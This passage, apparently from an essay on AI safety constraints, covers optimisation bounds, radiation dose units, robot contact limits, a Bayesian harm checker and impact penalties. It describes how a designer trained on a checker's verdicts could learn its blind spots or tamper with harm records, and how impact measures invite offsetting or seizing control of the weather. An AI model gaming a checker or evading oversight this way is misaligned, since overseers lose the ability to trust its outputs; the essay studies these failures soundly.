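Laboratories already use AI systems whose answers are a few numbers within fixed ranges. Many of these systems use Bayesian optimisation, in which a program fits a statistical model to the results so far. The program then predicts the result of each untried setting, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and recommends the next experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out the experiment and return the result to the program.

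*La Agente Óptima* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that closely resemble the chemical plant task. The agent must optimise the yield of a reaction on an automated platform within 20 experiments. It may vary the chemicals, the light intensity (0 to 100) and the time in the reactor (2 to 90 minutes) within listed bounds, and must keep everything else constant. It must also optimise "a green metric of your choice". The ranges are neutral, but the agent has to know what people mean by "green" to choose a sensible metric.

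Published ranges show how much a bound can settle before a program does anything. Wang, Parhizkar and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained composite Bayesian optimization for rational synthesis of polymeric particles*, made tiny plastic particles by electrospraying, in which a high voltage pulls a polymer solution into fine droplets that dry as they fly. The program recommended the settings, and could choose only from these:

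- a polymer concentration of 0.05 to 5 per cent
- a flow rate of 0.01 to 60 microlitres a minute
- a voltage of 10 to 18 kilovolts
- one of two solvents, chloroform or dimethylacetamide.

At their published precision, the ranges allow about 480 million recipes, so a recommendation carries less than 29 bits of information. Even if the pump ran at full speed all day, it would use only 86 millilitres of solution. The researchers could therefore work out the worst possible solvent leak without knowing which recipe the program would pick.

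The researchers wanted to make particles 300 nanometres and 3 micrometres across, sizes they chose for drug delivery, and stopped when the particles were within 10 per cent of the target size. The program received only the numbers, and it guided the researchers to both sizes in the laboratory. In a simulated test with a target of 18 micrometres, the program came very close after two rounds of two experiments. After ten rounds, ordinary Bayesian optimisation was still about 0.4 micrometres off, and random choice about 0.8.

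Many settings within the ranges still didn't work. Chloroform evaporates so fast that it clogs the nozzle at low flow rates, while dimethylacetamide evaporates so slowly that droplets splash on the collector at high rates. The program learned from failed experiments to avoid such settings. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers could narrow the ranges instead, but would then have fewer recipes to search.

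Learning from failures is reasonable when they are minor, such as having to clean a nozzle. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) found in benchmarks on computed problems that programs that balanced promising results against the risk of failure generally did better than simpler methods. It assumed that breaking a constraint is inconvenient rather than catastrophic. Safe Bayesian optimisation is for cases where breaking a constraint would be catastrophic, and it requires every experiment, including the first, to satisfy the constraint.

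How hard it is to replace a constraint with a physical bound depends on what the engineers know. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls known constraints straightforward, because engineers can check a setting before they try it. A flow rate of at most 60 microlitres a minute is one such constraint. The review's example of a safety constraint is that a reactor must never exceed a critical temperature. The limit is a number, but nobody knows in advance which settings will exceed it.

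One family of methods relies on a known maximum for how much the measured quantity can change per unit of input. Suppose the limit is 90 °C and the reactor peaks at 70 °C with a feed rate of 10 litres an hour. If each extra litre an hour adds at most 5 °C, every rate up to 14 litres an hour is safe. The program tries 14 and measures 76 °C. That leaves 14 degrees to spare, so rates up to 16.8 litres an hour are safe too, and the program can continue in this way without crossing the limit.

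The guarantee depends on the figure of 5 °C. If each extra litre actually adds 20 °C, the first step takes the reactor to 150 °C. Reactions that release heat are especially risky because the heat speeds up the reaction, which then releases more heat. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that researchers have reported safety violations with other methods when the settings of the statistical model were wrong, and that it isn't always clear how to choose those settings for an unfamiliar process. *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (2025) finds that people still have a limited understanding of how well such methods work in process engineering. So a bound in degrees Celsius can fail because someone misjudged the chemistry, even if no one is confused about what harm means.

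A more cautious figure makes the method safer but less useful. If the engineers assume 20 °C per litre, the program's first step can go only to 11 litres an hour, and each later step is shorter too. If the yield reaches 90 per cent only at settings that take the reactor to 95 °C, the program will not find an acceptable process within the 90 °C limit. Someone then has to decide whether the limit can be raised by five degrees, and to do that they need to know why it was set at 90 °C.

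## What knowledge of humans a constraint needs, and who must hold it

A reactor limit of 90 °C doesn't mention people, but somebody chose the number because an overheated reactor can harm them. In other limits, the unit also depends on human biology. Radiation shows the difference because specialists measure it in both grays and sieverts, and both units amount to joules per kilogram.

### Grays and sieverts

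The gray (Gy) is the unit of absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of material. One gray is one joule per kilogram of any material, so the chemist who has never heard of humans could measure it, but could not tell from the energy alone what a dose does to people. A whole-body dose of 4 grays warms the body by only about a thousandth of a degree, but it kills about half of those who receive it without medical care.

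The sievert (Sv) adjusts the absorbed dose for its effect on people. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most national rules follow, defines the adjustment in two steps:

equivalent dose to a tissue = radiation weight × absorbed dose

effective dose = sum over all tissues of (tissue weight × equivalent dose)

The radiation weight is 1 for gamma rays, X-rays and beta particles, 2 for protons, 20 for alpha particles, and between 2.5 and 21 for neutrons, depending on their energy. The tissue weights reflect how much each tissue contributes to the total risk of cancer and heritable damage. Japan's Ministry of the Environment, in *Various Factors*, lists ICRP's current weights, which date from 2007:

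| Tissue | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Red bone marrow, colon, lungs, stomach, breasts | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Gonads | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Bladder, oesophagus, liver, thyroid | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Bone surface, brain, salivary glands, skin | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| All remaining tissues together | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **Sum** | | **1.00** |

If gamma rays give the whole body an even dose of 1 milligray (mGy), the effective dose is 1 millisievert (mSv). Now suppose that an operator leans into the beam of a gamma-ray gauge, which many plants use to measure the level in a tank, and only the operator's head absorbs 1 mGy. The ministry's *Calculation of Equivalent Dose and Effective Dose* (2013) works through a head-only dose of this size. It counts the thyroid, brain and salivary glands in full, with 10 per cent of the bone marrow and 15 per cent of the skin:

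0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + (0.12 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.15) ≈ 0.07 mSv

If the operator instead breathes in dust that gives the lungs 1 mGy of alpha radiation, the effective dose is 20 × 0.12 × 1 = 2.4 mSv, more than thirty times as much. The exposed tissue absorbs the same energy per kilogram in both accidents.

The sievert is therefore defined relative to humans, and its weights change when doctors learn more about people. Studies of atomic-bomb survivors showed which organs are most prone to cancer after radiation. Surveys of the survivors' children and grandchildren found no heritable effects, so ICRP cut the weight for the gonads from 0.2 to 0.08 in 2007, as Japan's Ministry of the Environment explains. The same dose of gamma rays to the gonads then counted for less than half as many sieverts.

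A specialist can turn a limit in sieverts into one stated in purely physical terms. ICRP's limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year. To meet it, an engineer could write that the plant may add no more than 0.1 micrograys of gamma radiation an hour to the natural background at the fence. Somebody who stood there all year would receive about 0.88 mSv. A chemist could check this limit with a meter, without a table of organs.

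A limit in grays may depend on knowledge of people as much as one in sieverts does. Writing on behalf of ICRP, Harrison, Balonov and colleagues conclude in *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (2021) that limits to prevent direct damage to the skin, hands, feet and lens of the eye should in future be set in grays. The gray is a physical unit, but the limits would still be based on how radiation affects human eyes and skin.

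### Robots beside people

Industrial robots traditionally work behind fences. Some newer ones share a workspace with people and may bump into them, so engineers need to limit the force of the contact. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set force and pressure limits for different regions of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*.

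The 2016 specification allowed a robot to clamp a person's face with up to 65 newtons, a hand with 140 and a thigh with 220. It allowed more force in most places if the robot only pushed the person, who could then move away. The current standard keeps this distinction, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, which adds that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for large contact areas. A force of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre through a 5 cm² pad, but 1,000 through a screw tip of 0.05 cm².

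The pressure limits came partly from tests in which volunteers indicated when pressure began to hurt. The robot's controller needs only the limits and a force sensor, even though pain is an experience. Similarly, sound-level meters commonly subtract about 19 decibels from a 100-hertz hum because people hear low notes less well.

A threshold can summarise many facts about people. Researchers followed tens of thousands of atomic-bomb survivors for decades, ICRP condensed the results into fifteen tissue weights, and the engineer at the fence needs only one dose rate. The controller that shuts off the gamma source at that rate contains no representation of people.

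A robot needs more knowledge than this to follow a table of limits by body region. To apply a limit of 65 newtons to faces and 220 to thighs, it has to recognise which it has touched. Engineers can avoid the need for recognition by applying the lowest force limit, 65 newtons, and the lowest pressure limit to contact with anything. This is a sufficient bound, like the one that protected the aspirin plant's neighbours, but it leaves the customer with a slower and weaker robot.

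### What the numbers give away

Limits still give any system that receives them information about people. The table of contact forces shows where people are easiest to hurt. If a plant may make 55 decibels of noise by day but only 40 by night, a capable system might guess that the neighbours sleep at night.

Safety limits need to contain only a small amount of information about humans. If engineers choose a limit from 1,000 possible values, their choice conveys at most about 10 bits. Five such limits convey at most about 50 bits, roughly as much as six typed characters, whereas a language model learns from trillions of words.

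Even a few bits of information about humans can matter if they show where people are easily hurt. A robot with a sign error in its objective would do more damage with the table of body regions than with a single limit of 65 newtons. The single limit is therefore better in two ways, because it doesn't require the robot to recognize bodies and it reveals less about them.

### When the conditions change

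A more serious objection is that the numbers hold only in the conditions people set them for. The limit of 0.1 micrograys an hour assumes gamma rays. If the source gave off neutrons instead, the same meter reading could mean up to 21 times the effective dose, or about 18 mSv over a year.

ICRP's weights are also averages rather than descriptions of any particular person. Harrison and colleagues explain that effective dose applies to reference persons and is averaged across the sexes, and that the risk per sievert is averaged over ages and populations. They call effective dose an approximate indicator of possible risk, generally for doses below 100 mSv, and say it doesn't replace an analysis of a particular person's organs. It is therefore more suitable for a rule protecting a whole town than for a patient deciding about a scan.

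A similar problem arises when visitors enter a robot's workplace. The second part of ISO's robot standard does not cover workplaces that the public or non-working adults can access (ISO, 2025). If a school group walks through a factory, a robot that obeys every limit for adult workers might still break a child's finger. A controller that represents only forces cannot detect that children have arrived.

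Engineers can guard against some of these changes physically, for example with a neutron meter at the fence or a switch that stops the robot whenever the visitors' door opens. But somebody has to know which changes matter and keep up with the science. The ICRP has a group reviewing the radiation weights, and expects to have a draft for its critical reviewers in 2027 (ICRP, 2026).

### Bodies and minds

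The limits on radiation and robots depend mostly on knowledge of human bodies, whereas the case against human models concerns representations of people's preferences, judgments and behavior. A system can have a lot of the first kind of information and very little of the second.

A toxicity predictor is a program that uses a molecule's structure to estimate its toxic effects, such as how likely it is to damage liver cells. The program learns from laboratory tests on other molecules. It contains a lot of information about livers but none about how reviewers behave, such as which pages of a safety report they skip when tired.

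That difference matters for the dangers Kumar and Garrabrant describe, because information about how enzymes break down a solvent is of little use for manipulating people or predicting an auditor's judgement.

The worry about bugs also applies to systems that don't model minds. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had deliberately changed their drug-design program, which had no model of anyone's mind, to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. A design program that contains a toxicity predictor therefore needs strong protection against sign errors and against people who would make the change on purpose.

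Constraints against poisoning, burning, deafening, crushing and irradiating people require knowledge of human bodies but not of human minds. The designing system can hold this knowledge, or engineers can reduce it to limits for the system to follow, and either way the system does not need to predict what anybody wants. Separating bodies from minds helps much less with constraints against net harm, disruption, waste and unacceptable byproducts, because these depend on people's wishes, plans, markets and laws, and on how much risk people will tolerate.

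Even constraints about bodies contain a judgement about what to tolerate. ICRP's system assumes that at low doses the risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. If that is right, only a limit of zero would prevent all risk from added radiation. People had to decide that 1 mSv a year was low enough, because this can't be established from biology alone. They also decided to apply the same limits to all members of the public, even though risk varies with age and sex. Harrison and colleagues call the system "pragmatic, equitable, and workable". A designing system can obey the limit without information about fairness because ICRP has already made that judgement.

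### Who does the judging

Knowledge about humans has to be used at some point before a design is built. The main options are to leave it to the people who write the bounds to apply that knowledge, to build it into a separate checker that screens finished designs, or to build it into the designing system.

| Who holds the knowledge | What the designing system gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People who write the bounds | A few numbers | The bounds exclude good designs and miss unforeseen routes to harm |
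| A separate checker | At most, a verdict on each finished design | Many rejections, and a search for the checker's mistakes |
| The designing system | Information about people | Manipulation gets easier and audits lose independence |

Leaving the knowledge with people works best where one set of numbers serves many tasks. ICRP can spend eight years revising its recommendations because hospitals, mines and power stations all over the world will use them. Nobody will put that much work into finding out what one town expects of one aspirin plant, and a committee in another country wouldn't discover that the town relies on the factory whistle to know when to eat lunch.

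A checker can deal with such particulars without telling the designer about them, so the designer's task can remain entirely neutral. The designer proposes a complete process, and the checker, which may be a panel of townspeople, a computer program or both, accepts or rejects it.

### An estimate of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the mathematics of one possible checker. Harm is a variable H, which is 1 if an action violates the safety specification and 0 if it doesn't. The checker estimates the probability that H = 1 for each proposed action and rejects the action if the estimate is too high.

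The difficulty is that several theories of the world may fit the data, and they can disagree about the risk. The checker gives each theory a plausibility using Bayes' rule, which multiplies how plausible the theory was beforehand by how well it predicted the observations. Suppose that it has three theories about a residue from the aspirin plant:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted risk of harm |
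|---|---|---|
| The residue is inert | 0.6 | 1% |
| It irritates the lungs | 0.3 | 5% |
| It builds up in the liver | 0.1 | 40% |

The average risk, weighted by plausibility, is 6.1 per cent, so a checker that used the average would pass the process under a limit of 10 per cent. Bengio and colleagues want more caution, because the least plausible theory might be the true one. In one version of their method, the checker multiplies each theory's plausibility by its predicted risk, giving 0.006, 0.015 and 0.04, and adopts the theory with the highest product. That is the liver theory, so the checker takes the risk to be 40 per cent and rejects the process.

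They prove that, with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the true risk will be no higher than this cautious estimate. They have another method for agents, whose observations usually change as they act. The checker ranks the theories from most to least plausible and adds up their plausibilities in that order. It keeps each theory whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the total so far, including its own, and uses the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. With α = 0.2, the checker drops the liver theory and the process passes at 5 per cent, but with α = 0.05 it keeps the theory and the process fails.

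With this method, the chance that the true risk ever exceeds the estimate is at most δ, provided that the true theory is among the candidates from the start and α is less than δ times that theory's initial plausibility. If the true theory started at one in 1,000 and people accept a 5 per cent chance of failure, α has to be below 0.00005, so a theory with only one part in 20,000 of the total plausibility could block a design.

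Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. An agent learned which levers paid best, but the machine exploded and killed the agent if a single payout went above a threshold. With a very small α, the checker rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but won little. With α close to 1, it died often. At intermediate values, the method did about as well as averaging the theories.

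Even a checker given the true probabilities let many agents die when it allowed a 10 per cent risk per action. If every action carried that much risk, the chance of dying within 25 actions would be about 93 per cent. A checker for chemical plants would also need a limit on the total risk from everything it approves, because a risk that looks tolerable for one plant may not be tolerable for a thousand.

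In the gambling test, harm meant a payout above a set number, so the experiment did not test how to recognise harm to people. Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave that problem to future work. Developers need not write down a formula for harm, but they do need a source of data about when harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a language model that encodes human preferences might provide this data, though perhaps unreliably. Their method shows how cautiously a checker should use the knowledge of people it already has.

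### Fifty designs

A designer that lacks this knowledge will waste a lot of work. If 2 per cent of its designs pass, it needs 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 attempts on average. The chance that none of the first 50 passes is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, and it needs 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A program that produces one design a minute can make 149 attempts in only about two and a half hours.

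A mistake by the checker can do more than waste the designer's time, because it can let a harmful design through. Suppose that 2 per cent of designs are harmless, and that the checker passes all of them along with one in every 1,000 harmful designs. Out of 100,000 designs, it passes 2,000 harmless ones and 98 harmful ones. About one approved design in 21 is then harmful, although the checker catches 99.9 per cent of harmful designs. If only one design in 1,000 were harmless, about half of the approved designs would be harmful.

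Rejection also brings human judgement back into the designs. Even if the designer has no information about the town, a design that passes a one-in-fifty filter has been selected to suit whatever the checker uses to judge. In the terms Kumar and Garrabrant use for audits, the surviving design shares about 5.6 bits of information (the logarithm of 50 to base 2) with the checker's judgement.

If engineers also train the designer on the checker's verdicts, then after thousands of rejections the designer may contain a fair model of the checker, including its blind spots. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A related problem is that, as long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the theory "H is 1 when harm occurs" from "H is 1 when somebody records harm". If the checker relied on the second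 theory, an agent could satisfy it by interfering with the records.

Kumar and Garrabrant expected this kind of pressure to be fairly weak. That was reasonable for human auditors, who might manage a few rounds a month, but it is much less reassuring for an automatic checker, which can issue thousands of verdicts an hour.

Engineers can limit the damage by discarding rejected designs without training the designer on them, and by giving the final audit to people who took no part in the screening. They can also stop after a fixed number of attempts. If 2 per cent of designs passed, 200 attempts would produce at least one pass 98 per cent of the time. If none of the 200 passes, good designs are probably rarer than the engineers thought, and the next design to pass is more likely to be one of the checker's mistakes.

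### How well current models judge injury

Large AI models are obvious candidates for the checker, since they have already learned a great deal about people. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested how well such models understand physical danger. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, comes mostly from Google DeepMind's robotics group and has three parts:

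- 319 written scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments
- 287 short generated videos, some of which lead to an injury
- 164 generated images, each with a physical limit that a robot must respect.

In one written scenario, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options, estimate its severity, and then predict what would happen if somebody told the grandmother.

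GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right type of injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average, and scored 88.7 per cent on whether the risk was highly severe. They did worse at judging actions. The best scores were 74 per cent for the effect of an action and 66 per cent for the severity of the risk that remained afterwards. This may be because questions about actions require knowledge of people's minds as well as their bodies. For example, knowing that pills poison toddlers is enough to identify the injury, but judging whether telling the grandmother helps requires predicting what she will do next.

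Models were also less accurate on videos than on text. The gap was 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The image tests used limits that look much simpler. A robot might be limited to lifting 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model had to point to the objects in the picture that the robot could lift. The models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

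The tests differ in difficulty, so the results don't show that AI systems understand injuries better than they obey numerical limits. A random guess gets a quarter of the four-option questions right, while pointing to a single forbidden object counts as a violation. The models also had to estimate weights from a picture, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass uncertain. Weighing the objects would have settled many of these questions. Whether something weighs more than 20 kg is a neutral question, but a system can apply the limit reliably only if it can measure the weight.

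Some failures had nothing to do with measurement. One model was asked to point to items that were not hot from friction. It pointed to a glowing, smoking rope because it had reversed the request in its written reasoning and looked for items that violated the constraint. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 examples of reasoning that checks objects one at a time and marks whether each satisfies the constraint. The trained model violated constraints less often than any of the major models they tested.

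A score of 92.3 per cent would be poor for a checker. It can't be converted directly into a rate of wrongly approved designs, but the earlier example shows how low that rate has to be. If only 2 per cent of designs were harmless and a checker passed one in ten of the harmful ones, about five out of six approved designs would be harmful. The scenarios may also be easier than a checker's real work, because Jindal and colleagues removed those on which human raters disagreed. But they tested the models available in September 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

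### Knowledge inside the designer

A designing system with its own knowledge of people would not need fifty attempts. It could predict that a process would wake the neighbours, and make the pumps quieter before anyone complained. It could also raise problems that no bound covers and no checker looks for. Some tasks, such as designing the transit network, are hardly possible without this knowledge.

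A designer that can predict what the neighbours will object to can also predict what they will fail to notice, which makes the audit less independent. The designer can then anticipate the checker's verdicts more easily, even before the first rejection.

An intermediate arrangement gives the designer knowledge of human bodies and leaves knowledge of human minds to the checker. Suppose that out of 100 designs, 95 would injure someone, 3 would disrupt the town without injuring anyone, and 2 are fine. If the designer has reliable models of toxicity, burns and hearing, it can discard the 95. Two out of every five designs it submits are then fine, so it needs to submit 2.5 designs on average to get a fine one. If the checker still passes one bad design in 1,000, about one approved design in 670 is bad, compared with one in 21 when the designer can't discard the 95.

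This is possible only if the designer has not already learned about minds. A chemistry system trained on molecules and laboratory measurements might qualify. A language model trained on millions of arguments, apologies and advertisements would not, even if its users asked it only about chemistry.

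## Amounts of change and boundaries as substitutes for harm

Each physical bound limits only one quantity, and someone who knows about people has to choose the bound. Some researchers have instead looked for a single general, neutral concept that could replace "harm". Two candidates are the amount of change a system causes and the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings.

### A penalty for change

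A system that changes very little can't do much harm, so limiting the amount of change might spare people from having to say which changes are bad. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, express the idea as

U = u − μR

Here u is the system's score on its task, R is an impact measure, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The score u has an upper limit, since otherwise a system could make up for a huge impact with an even larger score. For the aspirin plant, u might be 1 for any yield of at least 90 per cent and 0 for anything less. With μ = 10, a process that reaches that yield gets a total of 0.8 if its impact is 0.02, but −2 if its impact is 0.3, which is worse than doing nothing.

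Measuring impact also requires a baseline world to compare with the actual one. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal.

### Adding up the atoms

The crudest version of R adds up how far every particle ends up from where it would otherwise have been. The chemist who has never heard of humans could in principle apply this definition, but it would be useless.

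The weather is chaotic, so even opening a valve eventually changes the weather everywhere. A few months later, the average air molecule might be 5,000 km from where it would have been. The atmosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁸ kg, so if each particle's displacement is weighted by its mass, the total comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ kilogram-metres whatever the system does. Human bodies weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kg altogether. If the system also killed everyone on Earth, the total would rise by only one part in five million, even if all the atoms in their bodies ended up 10,000 km out of place. The system could also steer a hurricane into a city with almost no effect on the total, since it is already moving all the air.

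The measure also rewards a system for cancelling out the good it does, which researchers call offsetting. If an AI cures cancer, people who would have died keep walking and eating, which moves a lot of atoms. The AI could lower its measured impact by killing the same number of people in some other way.

Stopping things from happening can score well too. If the baseline is the world at the moment the task begins, the ideal is a world where nothing moves again, including rivers and clocks. A better baseline is the world as it would have been without the AI, but a powerful system would still have a reason to take control of the weather and push the air back to where it would have been. Armstrong noticed another loophole. If two systems have the same task and each would finish it if the other stopped, each can correctly calculate that its own work makes almost no difference.

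Armstrong and Levinstein want an AI to have "no important impact", and they try to achieve this by counting only changes that someone could predict. Suppose the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then votes for Alice, and Alice wins by a single vote. The effect is large, but it doesn't count because nobody could have predicted it from the choice of apricots.

This deals with the weather, but it may excuse too much. If the AI releases a poison without knowing who will swallow it, it can't predict any particular person's death. It can predict the number of deaths, but only somebody who cares about deaths would think to measure that.

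In one version of their proposal, people describe the world using millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds in which all these quantities have the same values form a cell, and the impact is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max |P(cell, AI on) − P(cell, AI off)|

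The quantities don't have to matter in themselves. They act as tripwires, and the hope is that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of them. But with so many cells, each one is extremely improbable. An AI could move the world from a trillion equally likely cells to a completely different trillion, and no cell's probability would change by more than one in a trillion. Adding up the changes over all the cells would detect this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the formula.

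Another version checks that switching on the AI makes little expected difference to a large set of utility functions, which should include almost everything people care about. They suggest an AI could select the set. That AI would need to know a great deal about people.

### Keeping options open

Later researchers measured the loss of possibilities instead of the movement of matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that depends on which states of the world the system can still bring about. One of these colleagues was Ramana Kumar, the co-author of *Thoughts on Human Models*. Their measure is

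relative reachability penalty = average over all states of max(R₀ − R₁, 0)

R₁ is how easily the system can reach a given state from its current state, and R₀ is how easily it could have reached that state from the baseline. Both range from 0 (impossible) to 1. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count.

They tested this in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same time whether or not it touches the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because states that contain sushi can't be reached once the person has eaten it. The agent let the person eat when the baseline was instead what would have happened if it had done nothing.

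Krakovna and colleagues preferred a "stepwise" baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step. The agent is then penalized only once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. But doing nothing can be a poor baseline. In their example, a car is on a winding road and doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. A chemical plant raises the same problem, since a reactor that nobody controls may well overheat.

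Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. They give the agent some extra goals, which it doesn't pursue, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the reward the agent could collect for extra goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, multiplies by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from its reward.

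Suppose the agent has three extra goals and could collect rewards of 10, 6 and 4 for them if it did nothing. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it could collect 4, 6 and 3. The penalty is the sum of the changes, 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, and the total reward for doing nothing is 20. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default setting, pushing the crate reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 7 ÷ 20, or about 0.23.

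In one of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. An ordinary agent took that path, but an agent with the penalty took a longer one and left the crate where it could still be moved. Five extra goals were enough to produce this behavior, even though they were chosen at random and none of them involved crates. Turner and colleagues explain this by saying that abilities are correlated, so an agent that keeps the ability to pursue arbitrary goals usually also keeps the ability to pursue the one its designers had in mind.

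This result was striking because the agent avoided a side effect without any information about what people dislike. But the designers of a grid world have already left out almost everything that doesn't matter, such as the eddies in the air behind a crate.

The real world contains many irreversible changes, and few of them are important. A world with a vase, a beetle and a person, each either intact or destroyed, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Destroying the vase makes four of them unreachable, so if the number of steps needed to reach a state doesn't matter, the relative reachability penalty is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. The penalty is the same for destroying the beetle or killing the person. Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people value some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state a weight, which the system could learn from human feedback, but then the measure is no longer neutral.

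Another weakness of attainable utility preservation is that it measures what the agent could do, not what the people around it could do. If the plant's pumps keep the whole street awake, the system's own options stay much the same.

### What later work found

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, examined both methods and a related one, and concluded that none was ready for the real world. The methods assume that the agent can observe the whole state of its surroundings, and they rely on predictions that get worse the further ahead the agent looks. The agent also has to explore to learn the reachability of states or the values of its extra goals. What it learns in a simulation may not carry over to the real world, but if it explores in the real world, it can do damage before the penalty works properly. None of the methods can tell a large good effect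 from a large bad one. Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments to test these arguments, but the difficulty with exploring seems especially serious for a chemical plant.

Some later designs keep the subtraction and may be safer, but they are no longer neutral because they all depend on somebody's judgement about what is bad. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the random goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller AI models. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only changes for the worse, and combines this penalty with theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think and want. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts a weighted rate of harm instead of the impact that Armstrong and Levinstein subtracted.

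Work on language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, now focuses mostly on specific actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how the protocol that many of these agents use to connect to tools lets people label a tool as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific actions that a program can recognise, such as running a destructive command. It warns against penalising a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps at all.

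Even a well-aimed penalty can make a system less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents received requests for favours, some of which would harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team reduced the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of all requests that the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Automatic reports of downstream errors also cut the harm substantially, and the agents still granted most requests. With the reports, they could often do the favour more safely.

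### Pink cars

Suppose that people ask an AI to paint every car pink with as few other effects as possible. The owners gasp when they see their cars in the morning, which is a consequence of the task that the AI should allow. But if the AI used a paint made of tiny self-copying machines that went on to eat the owners, that would also be a consequence of the task.

If the AI has to minimise all consequences, it has a reason to stop the owners from noticing the paint job and gasping, perhaps by damaging their eyesight. If the rule exempts everything that follows from a finished paint job, the machines are free to spread. People want to exempt the gasps but not the spread of the machines, and the obvious difference is that people don't much mind gasping.

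A more neutral rule would permit the typical consequences of a task. Nearly every way of painting a car leads the owner to notice, but very few lead to self-copying machines. The chemist might be able to apply this rule with some method for counting the ways to paint a car. But typical consequences aren't always acceptable. If most ways of shutting down a damaged nuclear reactor release some radioactivity, people would want the AI to release much less than the typical amount.

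Victoria Krakovna has come to think that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She said so in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Shah thinks that a measure can hardly be objective (independent of human values), safe (ruling out every catastrophe) and useful all at once, though it can easily have two of these properties. For example, if the highest possible score on a task is 1, a penalty of 2 for doing anything at all is objective and safe, but it is not useful because the system will never act.

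Shah's best example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. If people had cared about being the best at board games more than about anything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though its physical effects would have been the same. A measure that ignores human values therefore could not rule out AlphaGo in that world while allowing it in ours.

This argument is more convincing against a perfect measure for every possible set of values than against a rough measure for one plant. The engineers could write a short list of consequences to exempt, such as lorries leaving with aspirin and people taking it for headaches, and have the system minimise the rest. The list would contain some information about people, but far less than a full account of what they value. Forgetting to exempt something would usually make the system too cautious, as with the list of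 substances that the plant may release.

An impact measure could also help people check a design. The system would list the predicted effects of a process from largest to smallest, and people would decide which ones they minded. The measure wouldn't need to separate good effects from bad ones, as long as it never scored an important effect as small. Particle displacement would fail this test because it would rank everyone's death far below effects on the weather.

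A contributor to the discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* expected such measures to be part of a solution to alignment, but doubted that researchers could solve them separately. This seems right for the general case, because ranking effects by importance requires knowing what is important.

### Living things and their boundaries

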